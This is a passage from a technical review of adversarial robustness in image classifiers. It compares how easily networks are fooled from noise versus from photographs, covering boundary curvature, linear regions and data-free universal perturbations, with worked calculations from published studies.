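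Ford and colleagues repeated the search starting from the noisy copies, using 1,000 copies of each image. For all five of their networks, the typical distance to an error was close to the limit set by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which only a half-space reaches. The boundary therefore also behaves as if it were nearly flat for noisy versions of an image. This does not establish the same for inputs that consist only of noise, because the noise here was still centred on a photograph.

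### A few strongly curved directions

The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input form a matrix called the Hessian, and each of its eigenvalues is the curvature of the loss along one direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews measurements of these eigenvalues, including one on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, where most were close to zero and a few were large. Plots in the review also show that the decision boundary is strongly curved in some planes and almost flat in others.

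This pattern is consistent with the success of the √d rule, because a random direction has only a small component along each curved direction. For example, if ten of 3,072 eigenvalues equal 10 and the others are zero, the average curvature along a random direction is 100/3072, or about 0.03. An attack that follows the gradient may move in a direction where the curvature is as high as 10. The curved directions are also similar from one image to another, which is relevant to universal perturbations.

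However, part of the pattern follows from the design of the network and would appear at almost any input. Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the Hessian of the usual training loss is

H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where the rows of W are the gradients of the scores and p is the list of class probabilities. This is exactly the Fisher information matrix G, which has rank at most C − 1. With ten classes, at least 3,063 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are therefore zero, both for a photograph and for random noise. The others come from the softmax function, and they can be large even if every decision boundary is flat. A short list of large eigenvalues is thus not in itself evidence of curved boundaries, or of a difference between data points and random inputs.

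An experimenter has to compare gradients at points further apart to detect bends between linear regions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that a ReLU network resembles a smooth function on a scale slightly larger than its linear regions. Curvature measured on that scale includes the changes in gradient between the regions an attack crosses.

### Training a network to be flatter

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has perturbed, flattens both the loss and the decision boundary. In the measurements on ResNet-18, the adversarially trained version had much lower curvature in its most curved directions. Curvature regularisation aims for the same flatness without running an attack during training. It adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the curvature. Computing the whole Hessian would be too expensive, but its effect on a chosen direction z can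 be approximated from the gradients at two nearby points:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h,

where ℓ is the loss and h is a small step length. A penalty on the size of this difference discourages the gradient from changing along z. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, defences that penalise curvature achieve robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, which can cost up to fifty times as much as ordinary training.

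A quadratic approximation of the loss shows how flattening can increase the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose an attack has to raise the loss by 1 to change the prediction, and the gradient has length 1. If the loss has no curvature, the attack needs a step of length 1. If the loss curves upwards along the gradient with a curvature of 10, the step length ε only has to satisfy ε + 5ε² = 1, which gives about 0.36. Removing the curvature while keeping the gradient the same would nearly triple the boundary distance.

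A flat boundary can still be very close to an input. According to the review, this distance, not the boundary's shape, determines how easy it is to fool the network on that input. Training for flatness makes a network more robust when it also moves the boundary away from the data.

### How far the gradient turns near test images

The measurements most relevant to a two-step attack compare gradients over the full length of a perturbation. Melamed and colleagues call this the mesoscopic scale. It lies between the microscopic scale, on which a ReLU network is exactly linear, and the macroscopic scale, on which its decision boundaries can be very complicated. They measure the relative change in gradient between an image x and a perturbed image x + v,

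α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

where N is the output of the network. If the network is linear between the two points, α is zero.

One experiment measured α for an ImageNet network and a CIFAR-100 network, with L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, at 100 evenly spaced points along each perturbation. For random directions, α stayed very small throughout. For steps along the gradient, α also changed very little from one point to the next, but these changes accumulated, and α varied much more between images. Its average was nearly the same for the two networks, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many entries as CIFAR-100 inputs. In a second experiment, the class scores along adversarial directions stayed close to those of a linear approximation made at the original image.

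When a network is this close to linear, a second step needs to correct the direction of the first only slightly. In a simple model, the gradient has a constant length but turns by an angle θ after 60% of the perturbation budget is used. A straight step then raises the loss in proportion to 0.6 + 0.4 cos θ, while a path that turns with the gradient raises it in proportion to 1.

| Turn of the gradient | Smallest possible α | Equivalent increase in budget |
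|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.6% |
| 20° | 0.34 | 2.5% |
| 35° | 0.57 | 7.8% |
| 50° | 0.77 | 16.7% |

On Tron and colleagues' ReLU network for MNIST, adding TSSA's second step had about the same effect as increasing the budget by 8%. If turning were the only cause, the typical turn would be about 35 degrees, and the network would be far from linear over the length of the attack. Less frequent overshooting could explain part of the gain, in which case the typical turn would be smaller.

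The two sets of results are compatible because Melamed and colleagues measured α only on networks trained to resist attacks. Such networks are unusually flat, and Tron and colleagues describe no adversarial training for theirs. Updating the direction may therefore help less on robust networks than on ordinary ones. Linearity also varies between images on robust networks. Melamed and colleagues found that the scores looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack had failed to fool the network, and they suggest that such images account for the high variance of α in adversarial directions. If so, a curvature correction would be most useful on the images where the network is hardest to fool.

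They also proved a theorem that explains why networks might be almost linear near data. It applies to two-layer networks with a smooth activation function and training data confined to a subspace of the input space. Training changes the first-layer weights only by adding multiples of data points, so the weight components perpendicular to the subspace keep their random initial values. The trained network is therefore nearly linear in those directions, as a random network is, and the gradient along them changes little as the input moves off the subspace.

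When inputs are scaled to have length up to about √d, the theorem applies to perturbations that start on the subspace and are much shorter than √d. If the subspace has few dimensions, a random input of length about √d is too far from it for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore gives a reason why the network is nearly linear around data but doesn't cover how it behaves around noise.

### Random inputs compared with digits

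Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured trained networks near data and far from it. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and followed its output around closed loops in the input space. Some loops passed through three training digits, either of the same class or of different classes. Others were random ellipses built from two vectors of Gaussian noise. Each point on such an ellipse is, on its own, a standard Gaussian input, so they could use these loops to measure the network at random inputs. The points also have about the same average norm as the digits, because they had normalised the images.

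At each point, they measured the Jacobian norm, the overall size of the derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the input. They also counted transitions, the places along a loop where a neuron switches on or off and the input enters a new linear region. Both measures were roughly constant along the random ellipses and much lower near training digits. Between digits, both were lower on loops through a single class than on loops through different classes, probably because mixtures of images of the same digit look more like real digits.

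The difference in Jacobian norm does not by itself show that random inputs are closer to a decision boundary. Novak and colleagues derive that the norm for the correct class is approximately proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that class. For a digit that the network classifies with 99.9% confidence, p(1 − p) is 0.001, and for an input at 60% confidence it is 0.24. The second input would appear 240 times as sensitive even if the class scores changed equally fast at both. Training raises confidence on the training digits, so the norm should drop somewhat near them.

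Transitions do not depend on confidence, and they are closer to what a two-step attack would exploit, because the gradient of a score can change only at a transition. But Novak and colleagues counted every transition equally, whether it turned the gradient by a large angle or hardly at all. Measuring the size of each change would have given the curvature along the loop, but it would have taken much more computation. Their result is evidence that there are more places where the gradient can turn around random inputs than around digits.

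In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measured the density of linear regions during training. Around each chosen point, they took nearby points in 25 random directions and counted the neurons whose sign differed among them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this density usually fell at first, then rose around the data while the network learned to fit them. Much later it fell again, as the edges of the linear regions moved away from training and test images and gathered near the decision boundary. In one MNIST network, two windows near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows of the same area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

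Comparing data points only with random inputs would have missed this movement, because on MNIST the density also fell around uniformly random points in the last phase. The contrast grew between the decision boundary and everywhere else that was sampled. An attack starts in a smooth area around a digit but may have to cross many region edges shortly before the prediction changes. If so, the gradient at the starting point would be a poor guide to the last part of the path, and recomputing the direction there could help.

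In an experiment with 1,000 MNIST images and batches of 200, this phase began after about 10,000 updates, or 2,000 passes through the training set. It started earlier with larger training sets and was weaker with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. A ResNet-18 trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset showed no sign of the phase, and the density around test images kept rising. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that networks whose weights stay close to their initial values barely change their linear regions during training. Networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how smooth they are around data.

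Humayun and colleagues also found that networks became more robust during the last phase. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation or adversarial training eventually classified adversarial CIFAR-10 images almost as accurately as ordinary ones. An attack can fail on a very confident network because the gradients are too small to follow, so high accuracy under a short gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose in a separate test, so small gradients are less likely to explain the whole improvement.

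Uniform noise also tends to lie farther from the origin than digits do. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a uniformly random image of MNIST size has a length of about 16, and an average digit has a length of about 9. Humayun and colleagues found that in an untrained network, the density of linear regions falls with distance from the origin. A difference between digits and uniform noise could therefore partly reflect their lengths. The Gaussian ellipses of Novak and colleagues avoid most of this problem.

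The density measurements also cover much smaller distances than an attack does. Humayun and colleagues generally used frames with a radius of 0.005, while an L2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST is 300 times as long. They saw similar trends with larger frames, but the network distorts these more from layer to layer, which makes the count less reliable. So neither density nor transitions can predict how much a two-step attack would gain on random inputs. Measuring α on noise and on test images, with the same network and budget, would show directly whether the gradient turns more on one than on the other.

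## The same networks attacked from noise and from images

Several groups have attacked the same trained networks starting from both noise and photographs. These experiments test directly which starting point makes a network easier to fool, whereas gradients and linear regions give only indirect evidence. The groups' results differ, partly because they define a successful attack differently.

### One gradient step from Gaussian noise

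Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) ran the oldest of these experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. They fed standard Gaussian noise to several classifiers, using 10,000 images of MNIST size and 1,000 of CIFAR-10 size. A good classifier should not be confident that noise shows anything, so they counted an error whenever a classifier gave one class a probability above 50%.

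| Network | Dataset | Errors on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout, separate output for each digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (a linear model) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the errors to linearity, because the scores of a nearly linear model grow as the input moves away from the data. A Gaussian input of MNIST size has about three times the norm of a digit, so the errors reflect its norm as well as its randomness. An RBF network responds only to inputs near a stored centre, so it does not classify noise with confidence.

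These rates measure false alarms on unperturbed noise, not fooling rates, but the predicted labels also give a lower bound on fooling rates. Of the noise images that the CIFAR-10 network confidently misclassified, it labelled 49.7% as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. It therefore labelled between 46% and 53% of all the noise images as frogs, depending on its labels for the 6.6% on which it was unsure. With the labels split into frogs and everything else, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum fooling rate of about 68% for a perfect attack with an L2 budget of 1. The MNIST maxout network labelled about 45% of its noise images as 5s, which gives the same minimum. Both networks therefore spread noise over enough classes to make the guarantee strong.

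Goodfellow and colleagues then attacked the noise by adding ε∇p(i | x) to a noise image x, a single step along the gradient of class i's probability, to make the CIFAR-10 network predict that class. Averaged over the ten classes, the step succeeded 75.3% of the time. It always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, so an attacker would need about four noise images to get one classified as an airplane. The result for trucks is more informative than the result for frogs, because the network had already labelled about half of the noise as frogs but had not confidently labelled any of it as a truck.

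The paper does not state the length of the step. Its text describes a plain gradient step, while the caption under the example images describes a step along the signs of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 test images, the fast gradient sign method with an L∞ budget of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%. The two percentages do not show which starting point was easier to attack, because the attack on images could end in any wrong class, while the attack on noise had to reach a chosen one.

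Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on real images. One fast gradient sign step from the noise could still fool it. So a network can respond correctly to noise and still have a decision boundary near it, as it can with photographs.

### Noise, digits and photographs in two-class networks

In *Adversarial robustness guarantees for random deep neural networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) measured how far random inputs and real images are from the decision boundary of the same networks. They trained small residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, to separate odd from even digits on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the task was to separate airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same here because, with two classes, there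 is only one wrong class to reach.

The random inputs had uniformly random pixel values. De Palma and colleagues ran several attacks on each input and kept the smallest successful perturbation in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. For both noise and images, they counted any change from the network's original prediction as a success. For their plots of trained networks, they attacked 20 inputs on each of 250 networks.

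The experiments also covered untrained networks, for which the paper's theorem guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary proportional to the input's L2 length. Uniform noise the size of an MNIST image has about 1.8 times the L2 length of a digit, so before training the guaranteed distance is larger for noise. Training on MNIST moved the boundary closer to the noise but left its distance from training and test digits about the same. Training on CIFAR-10 reduced the distance to the boundary by a factor of roughly three for both noise and photographs.

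De Palma and colleagues suggest that MNIST is easier because all its digits have the same black background and fill the image similarly, so a network can place them far from any boundary. The CIFAR-10 photographs vary more, and the networks partly memorised them, with an average accuracy of 98.8% on the training set and 82.5% on the test set. The choice of classes probably contributed too. Each side of the CIFAR-10 task contains both animals and vehicles, and a boundary that separates deer and frogs from cats and dogs may have to pass close to many photographs.

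For noise, the boundary distance rose linearly with its percentile over most of the range, so if a small budget fools 10% of noise images, twice that budget fools about 20%. The flat boundary in the Gaussian example has the same property at small budgets. For real images, the relationship was linear only in the middle of the range. The networks classified most real images confidently, so fewer were very close to the boundary than expected from a linear relationship. At very small budgets, noise could therefore have a higher fooling rate than real images, even on a network where both have the same median distance.

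### Attacks that start outside the training data

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) measured how often attacks succeeded against networks trained to resist them. They were interested in systems that receive inputs unlike their training data, such as a traffic sign classifier that encounters a shop logo. For each training dataset, they took the attacks' starting points from five other sources, including photographs of other objects and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise.

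The attacks used projected gradient descent with 100 to 1,000 steps, mostly within an L∞ limit. Each attack had to make the network predict a particular class, either one chosen at random or the class with the lowest predicted probability. The limits were the same for all sources of starting images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Success from CIFAR-10 images | Success from outside inputs | Source of outside inputs |
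|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 100% | ImageNet photographs |
| Adversarially trained | 22.9% | 87.9% | Gaussian noise |
| Trained for provable robustness | 15.1% | 29.1% | Gaussian noise |

The table gives one outside source for each network, probably the most successful one, since the ratio of 87.9% to 22.9% matches the paper's claim of success rates up to four times higher. The result for the adversarially trained network is still the clearest evidence that a network can be much easier to fool from noise than from images. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which perturbs only images from the dataset. It trains the network to keep its answers stable around those images, but not around noise.

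Training for provable robustness minimises an upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, but only around the training images. Even so, attacks from noise succeeded against the resulting network less than a third of the time. This network classified only 66.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 87.2% for the adversarially trained one. It may respond weakly to small changes in any input, including noise. When attacks from noise succeeded, its average confidence in the target class was only 32%, compared with 86% for the adversarially trained network.

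Attacks from noise and from images always succeed on the undefended network, so their fooling rates are the same. At this budget, the rates don't indicate which kind of input was closer to the target class, though a smaller budget might produce different rates.

Sehwag and colleagues chose targeted attacks partly because out-of-distribution inputs have no true label. An untargeted attack such as AutoAttack could use the network's own prediction as the label instead. It could then run on noise and photographs with the same settings, and its results would be ordinary fooling rates.

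As a defence, Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" class for outside inputs and included perturbed outside inputs in adversarial training. Training on as little as 0.5% of an outside dataset improved robustness substantially, and some of the improvement carried over to sources left out of training. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on unperturbed noise, but a gradient step from noise could still fool it. The two results suggest that a network learns to resist attacks that start from noise only if its training includes adversarially perturbed noise.

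### The perceptual manifold of a class

Distances can still differ when success rates have reached 100%. Salvatore and colleagues measured them for 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracies ranged from 0% to at least 71%. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by gradient ascent from uniform noise. After each step, they reset any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

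"Manifold" usually means a curve or surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, but this set is a solid region. If the network is 95% confident about an image, a small enough change in any direction leaves it more than 90% confident, so the region has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. The dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues report describe how widely the samples spread. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

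d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. Two directions with equal variance give d = 2. If one has nine times the variance of the other, d is only 1.22.

The ordinary network's ratio of about 3,060 is almost identical to the ratio for unaltered noise, which is about 3,063 when estimated from a million samples, the size of the largest sets that Salvatore and colleagues used. The ratio therefore mainly shows that gradient ascent barely changed the noise before the network became confident. This is evidence that the network is fragile, but it is hardly independent of the distance from noise, since both numbers depend on how far the samples moved.

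The most robust networks have ratios of about 250, so ascent changed the noise a great deal. The ratios also vary between classes. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples still looked like noise. A network with a robust accuracy of 71% had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and people could recognise these animals in some of the samples. If a horse is recognisable in a sample, the attack has partly drawn one, so "horse" is a reasonable answer.

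The 90% threshold is also more demanding for robust networks. They are typically 60% to 70% confident on correctly classified test images, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. Noise might therefore be far from a robust network's 90% region even if it were close to a decision boundary. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would make it easier to tell whether noise is far from a decision boundary or only far from the 90% region.

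Larger inputs gave similar results. On ImageNet, with the threshold lowered to 80%, an ordinary ResNet-50 had ratios above 130,000 out of 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against vague descriptions, and white noise scores about 0.25, but ascent from noise reached 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom". It also reached 0.6 for a meaningless string of letters, and the samples had similar dimensions.

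### Working through the ellipsoid formula

In the formula of Salvatore and colleagues, an ellipsoid of d dimensions stands in for a class region in a space of D dimensions. Its average squared distance from uniform noise is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The factor of 1/6 comes from assuming that the noise image and the ellipsoid's centre are independent and uniform. Each entry of either has a variance of 1/12, so each entry of their difference has a variance of 1/6. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second covers the other d directions, where a sphere replaces the ellipsoid. The sphere's radius R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

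The radii in the simulation are uniformly distributed between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid, similar to the photographs of a class, gives a first term of 3,052/6, or about 509. The second term is zero because √(20/6) is only 1.8. The distance is then about 22.6, nearly the same as between two independent noise images.

For 3,060 dimensions, the first term is 12/6 = 2. In the second term, √(3,060/6) is 22.6, which exceeds R by 3.3 and adds 10.9. The formula therefore gives a squared distance of about 13, or a distance of 3.6. Salvatore and colleagues quote a squared distance of about 50 for ellipsoids of full dimension, which seems to come from their simulation. The results differ because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A real ellipsoid with radii from 6 to 30 is narrow in many directions, and it is mainly in these directions that noise lies outside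 it. Calculating the squared distance to the ellipsoid itself gives about 53. The formula is thus accurate for low dimensions but gives a squared distance about four times too small for high ones, although the distance still falls as the dimension rises.

In the networks, the squared distance from noise to the perceptual manifold also fell as the manifold's dimension increased, from about 600 at the lowest dimensions towards zero. Salvatore and colleagues point out that these distances are upper bounds, because gradient ascent may not find the nearest point of the manifold.

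For robust networks, the bound seems to be loose. The ellipsoid formula cannot exceed 3,072/6 = 512, and ordinary photographs provide a more direct check. CIFAR-10 pixels average about 0.47 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical photograph is at a squared distance of about 450 from uniform noise. If a network is more than 90% confident about one typical photograph of a class, that photograph belongs to the manifold, and the true squared distance cannot be much more than 450. Gradient ascent was also harder on robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum, mostly for the more robust networks, and could not complete the ascent for two combinations of network and class. Some of the increase in distance with robustness may therefore come from a less efficient search.

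### Distances from photographs

To check whether noise is a good substitute for real images, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the ascent from photographs of the other classes, with the truck class as the target. Across the networks, the distance from photographs correlated strongly with the distance from noise and was consistently slightly lower. They conclude that their arguments about noise also apply to natural images.

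The correlation supports using noise to rank these networks. It is weaker evidence about individual inputs, because networks that range from undefended to highly robust would probably rank similarly under many measures of distance. The check also covers only one class, and results could differ for others, such as ships or frogs, because networks distribute noise unevenly among their classes.

Photographs may start slightly closer than noise to the samples in the truck manifold simply because their pixels are less extreme. Two independent uniform noise images have an average squared distance of 512, compared with about 450 for a photograph and a noise image. If the samples in the truck manifold still resemble noise, a photograph starts about 12% closer to them in squared distance. This could account for a small difference on the robust networks, where ascent has to travel far. Using noise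 with the same mean and variance as the photographs would remove the effect.

The scale of the measurements also makes them hard to translate into fooling rates. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 length of at most 3, which is 0.5% of the range from 0 to 600. On a robust network, whether the squared distance is 400 or 450 has no effect on success at this budget.

An attack can succeed less often on the kind of input that is closer, on average, to another class. Suppose eight of ten noise images are 1 unit from another class and the other two are 20 units away, while ten photographs are all 3 units away. The photographs are closer on average (3 units compared with 4.8), but a perfect attack with a budget of 2 units succeeds on 80% of the noise images and none of the photographs.

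### Whether the choice of target explains the disagreement

According to the mathematics of random inputs, data can be much farther from the decision boundary than noise is. Salvatore and colleagues found that photographs were slightly closer than noise to being confidently classified as "truck". Both can be true because an input can be next to a decision boundary and still be far from any that the network would classify as a truck. The network of Goodfellow and colleagues classified most noise as frogs or a few other animals, so an untargeted attack would often only need to move the noise from one of these classes to another. The low success rate for airplanes shows how much harder it can be to reach a particular class.

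Sehwag and colleagues found an adversarially trained network much easier to fool from noise than from images. The choice of target cannot explain this, since their attacks also had to reach a particular class. But they counted an attack as successful once the target became the most likely class, whereas Salvatore and colleagues required 90% confidence.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a network gives its first choice a probability of 15% on a noise image and 65% on a photograph, and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. Suppose also that each unit of distance raises the target's score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

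| Starting point | Distance until the target is the most likely class | Distance until the target reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Noise image | 0.46 | 4.46 |
| Photograph | 2.82 | 5.40 |

The photograph is six times as far as the noise image from a change of label, but only 1.2 times as far from 90% confidence. After the label changes, the noise image has to move another 4.00 units to reach 90%, compared with 2.58 for the photograph, which offsets more than half of the initial difference in distance. A high threshold can therefore hide a large difference in how easily an attack changes the prediction. In this model the noise image is still slightly closer to 90% confidence, so the threshold alone does not explain why Salvatore and colleagues found the opposite. Their result might instead be explained by photographs having less extreme pixels.

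The two-class networks of De Palma and colleagues avoid both complications, because there is only one other class and any change of prediction counts as success. Training brought the boundary closer to noise on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but closer to the dataset's images only on CIFAR-10. The effect of training therefore depends on the dataset, even with the same definition of success.

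## Universal perturbations made with and without data

The attacks in the previous sections compute a new perturbation for every input, whereas a universal perturbation is one δ that the attacker adds to every image. Some attackers build δ from noise because they have no photographs, but researchers still test it on real photographs. The fooling rates are therefore measured on data points, even when the attacker used only random inputs to build δ.

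### Accumulating small perturbations

The original algorithm, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needs a set of images. In their main experiment they used 10,000 from the ImageNet training set, or ten per class. The algorithm starts with δ = 0 and takes the images in turn:

1. Add the current δ to the image. If the prediction changes, go on to the next image.
2. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that takes the image across the decision boundary, and add it to δ.
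3. If δ is now over the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the budget.

The algorithm passes through the set repeatedly until δ fools a target share of the images. Several passes are useful because updating δ to fool one image can stop it from fooling another.

With an L∞ budget of 10 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, the fooling rates on 50,000 new images ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. With an L2 budget of 2,000, they ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%. The rates on the images used to build δ were almost the same, so δ had not overfit to those images. Even when built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, δ fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. A random perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, on only 10% of images, compared with 85% for the universal one.

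The perturbations also work on other networks. One made for VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on more than 53% of images. GoogLeNet gave most fooled images one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

### Raising activations without images

Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, built universal perturbations without feeding the network any images. With no predictions to change, they looked for a δ that excites the network's convolutional layers as strongly as possible. If aᵢ(δ) is the average activation of layer i when the input is δ alone, the method maximises

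Σ log aᵢ(δ), subject to an L∞ budget of 10.

The logarithm rewards doubling a weak layer's activation as much as doubling a strong one's, so δ has to disturb all the layers. When an attacker adds δ to a photograph, the spurious activations should overwhelm the useful ones. The method took about two minutes on GoogLeNet, compared with nearly four hours for the original algorithm, but its fooling rate was 56.4%.

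*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) replaced the average activation with its L2 norm. It also tested versions in which the network receives δ added to either Gaussian noise or real training images. The noise has the mean of the training images and 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. The next table compares these versions on the ImageNet validation set, with the published rates of the original algorithm in the last column.

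| Network | Random perturbation | No data | Matched noise | Real images | Original algorithm, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

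The average fooling rate is 57.6% with no data, 69.2% with noise and 81.3% with images, so noise gives about half the improvement that images do. Mopuri and colleagues explain that δ alone has values between −10 and 10, while a photograph's pixels go up to 255, so a δ designed alone may have little effect on neurons that are already responding to a much stronger signal. Noise corrects this mismatch in scale but lacks the edges and textures of photographs, which seem to matter most on ResNet-152, where real images add another 29 points.

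Two "data-free" methods still used images to choose which version of δ to keep, though not to calculate gradients. Mopuri, Garg and Babu used 1,000 held-out images, and Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu used 1,000 photographs from another dataset, Pascal VOC.

### Why noise fails in the original algorithm

Mopuri and colleagues also ran the original algorithm on GoogLeNet with matched noise in place of images. The resulting perturbation fooled the network on 10.6% of photographs, compared with 10.3% for a random perturbation. With no input other than δ, the algorithm did not converge. The same noise raises the activation method's fooling rate on this network by 13 points, but it barely helps the original algorithm, which works by crossing decision boundaries.

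Photographs from a different dataset only partly substitute for ImageNet photographs. When Mopuri, Garg and Babu gave the original algorithm 10,000 pictures from Places-205, a dataset of scenes, its fooling rate on ImageNet photographs was 28.2% for GoogLeNet and 73.1% for CaffeNet. The steps that cross the decision boundary for scenes evidently also work for many ImageNet photographs on CaffeNet, but for far fewer on GoogLeNet.

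The rate of 10.6% doesn't show that predictions on noise are hard to change, because nobody counted how often δ changed the prediction on the noise itself. The rate on photographs could be low because noise lies close to a decision boundary, so that the algorithm reached its target on noise with a δ too small to change many predictions on photographs. It could also be low because noise lies far from any boundary, so that the algorithm used its whole budget without finding a useful perturbation. The "matched noise" column in the table has the same limitation, since the activation method never tries to change a prediction on noise. Adding each finished δ to fresh noise images and counting the changed predictions would show how easily predictions on noise change, and would take little compute.

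### Newer methods and the value of data

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) uses the perturbation itself as the source of artificial images. A universal perturbation contains patterns that the network classifies as objects. DenseNet-121, for example, classified a perturbation made for it as a safe, and regions cropped from that perturbation as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. The method adds noise to the current perturbation δ, cuts out random regions, enlarges them and uses them in place of photographs. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles each one and updates δ to raise the network's activations, giving more weight to the samples that δ has affected least.

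The next table shows fooling rates from their paper with an L∞ budget of 10/255. Each δ is tested on the network it was made for. AT-UAP is a 2022 method with a version for each setting, and SGA-UAP is a 2023 method that uses images.

| Network | AT-UAP, no data | Lee and colleagues, no data | AT-UAP, real images | SGA-UAP, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.7% | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
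| VGG-16 | 94.5% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 92.9% | 94.7% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.6% | 81.4% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.2% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Average | 88.0% | 90.0% | 94.9% | 95.9% |

The rates in this table are not directly comparable with those from 2018, so comparisons within one paper are safer. For the activation method of Mopuri and colleagues, Lee and colleagues list 90.0% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, whereas the original paper gives 63.1% and 71.4% with matched noise. Lee and colleagues don't discuss these differences, which could come from using different trained copies of the networks.

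Comparing the two versions of AT-UAP comes closest to measuring how much data helps. Real images raise the fooling rate by 6.9 points on average, with a gain of 0.4 points on AlexNet and 18.4 on ResNet-152. An attacker without images still has the network, which was trained on a million photographs, so these figures measure only what the images add to the information already in the weights.

Perturbations made without data can transfer better to other networks than those made with images. The ones Lee and colleagues made on ResNet-152 without data fooled the other four networks on 77.7% of images on average, compared with 69.1% for SGA-UAP, which uses images. Their method also had the higher average for three of the other four starting networks, the exception being GoogLeNet. Some of this advantage probably comes from the rotations and other transformations they used. The fooling rate fell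 when they applied these to pure noise, so the transformations seem to need inputs with some structure.

Data-free methods work much worse on transformers, a newer type of network. A perturbation made for the vision transformer DeiT3 fooled it on only 9.5% of images, about the rate at which a random perturbation fools the older networks. The same perturbation fooled the five older networks on 43% of images. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the method having been designed for convolutional networks. They also used 1,000 ImageNet training images to choose several settings, so this method is not wholly data-free either.

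*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses artificial images to train a universal perturbation against image-editing models. The images are random jigsaw patterns with blurred edges, and they become more complex as training proceeds. Image-editing models produce pictures instead of class labels, so the attack has no fooling rate in the sense used here.

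### Shared directions and curved boundaries

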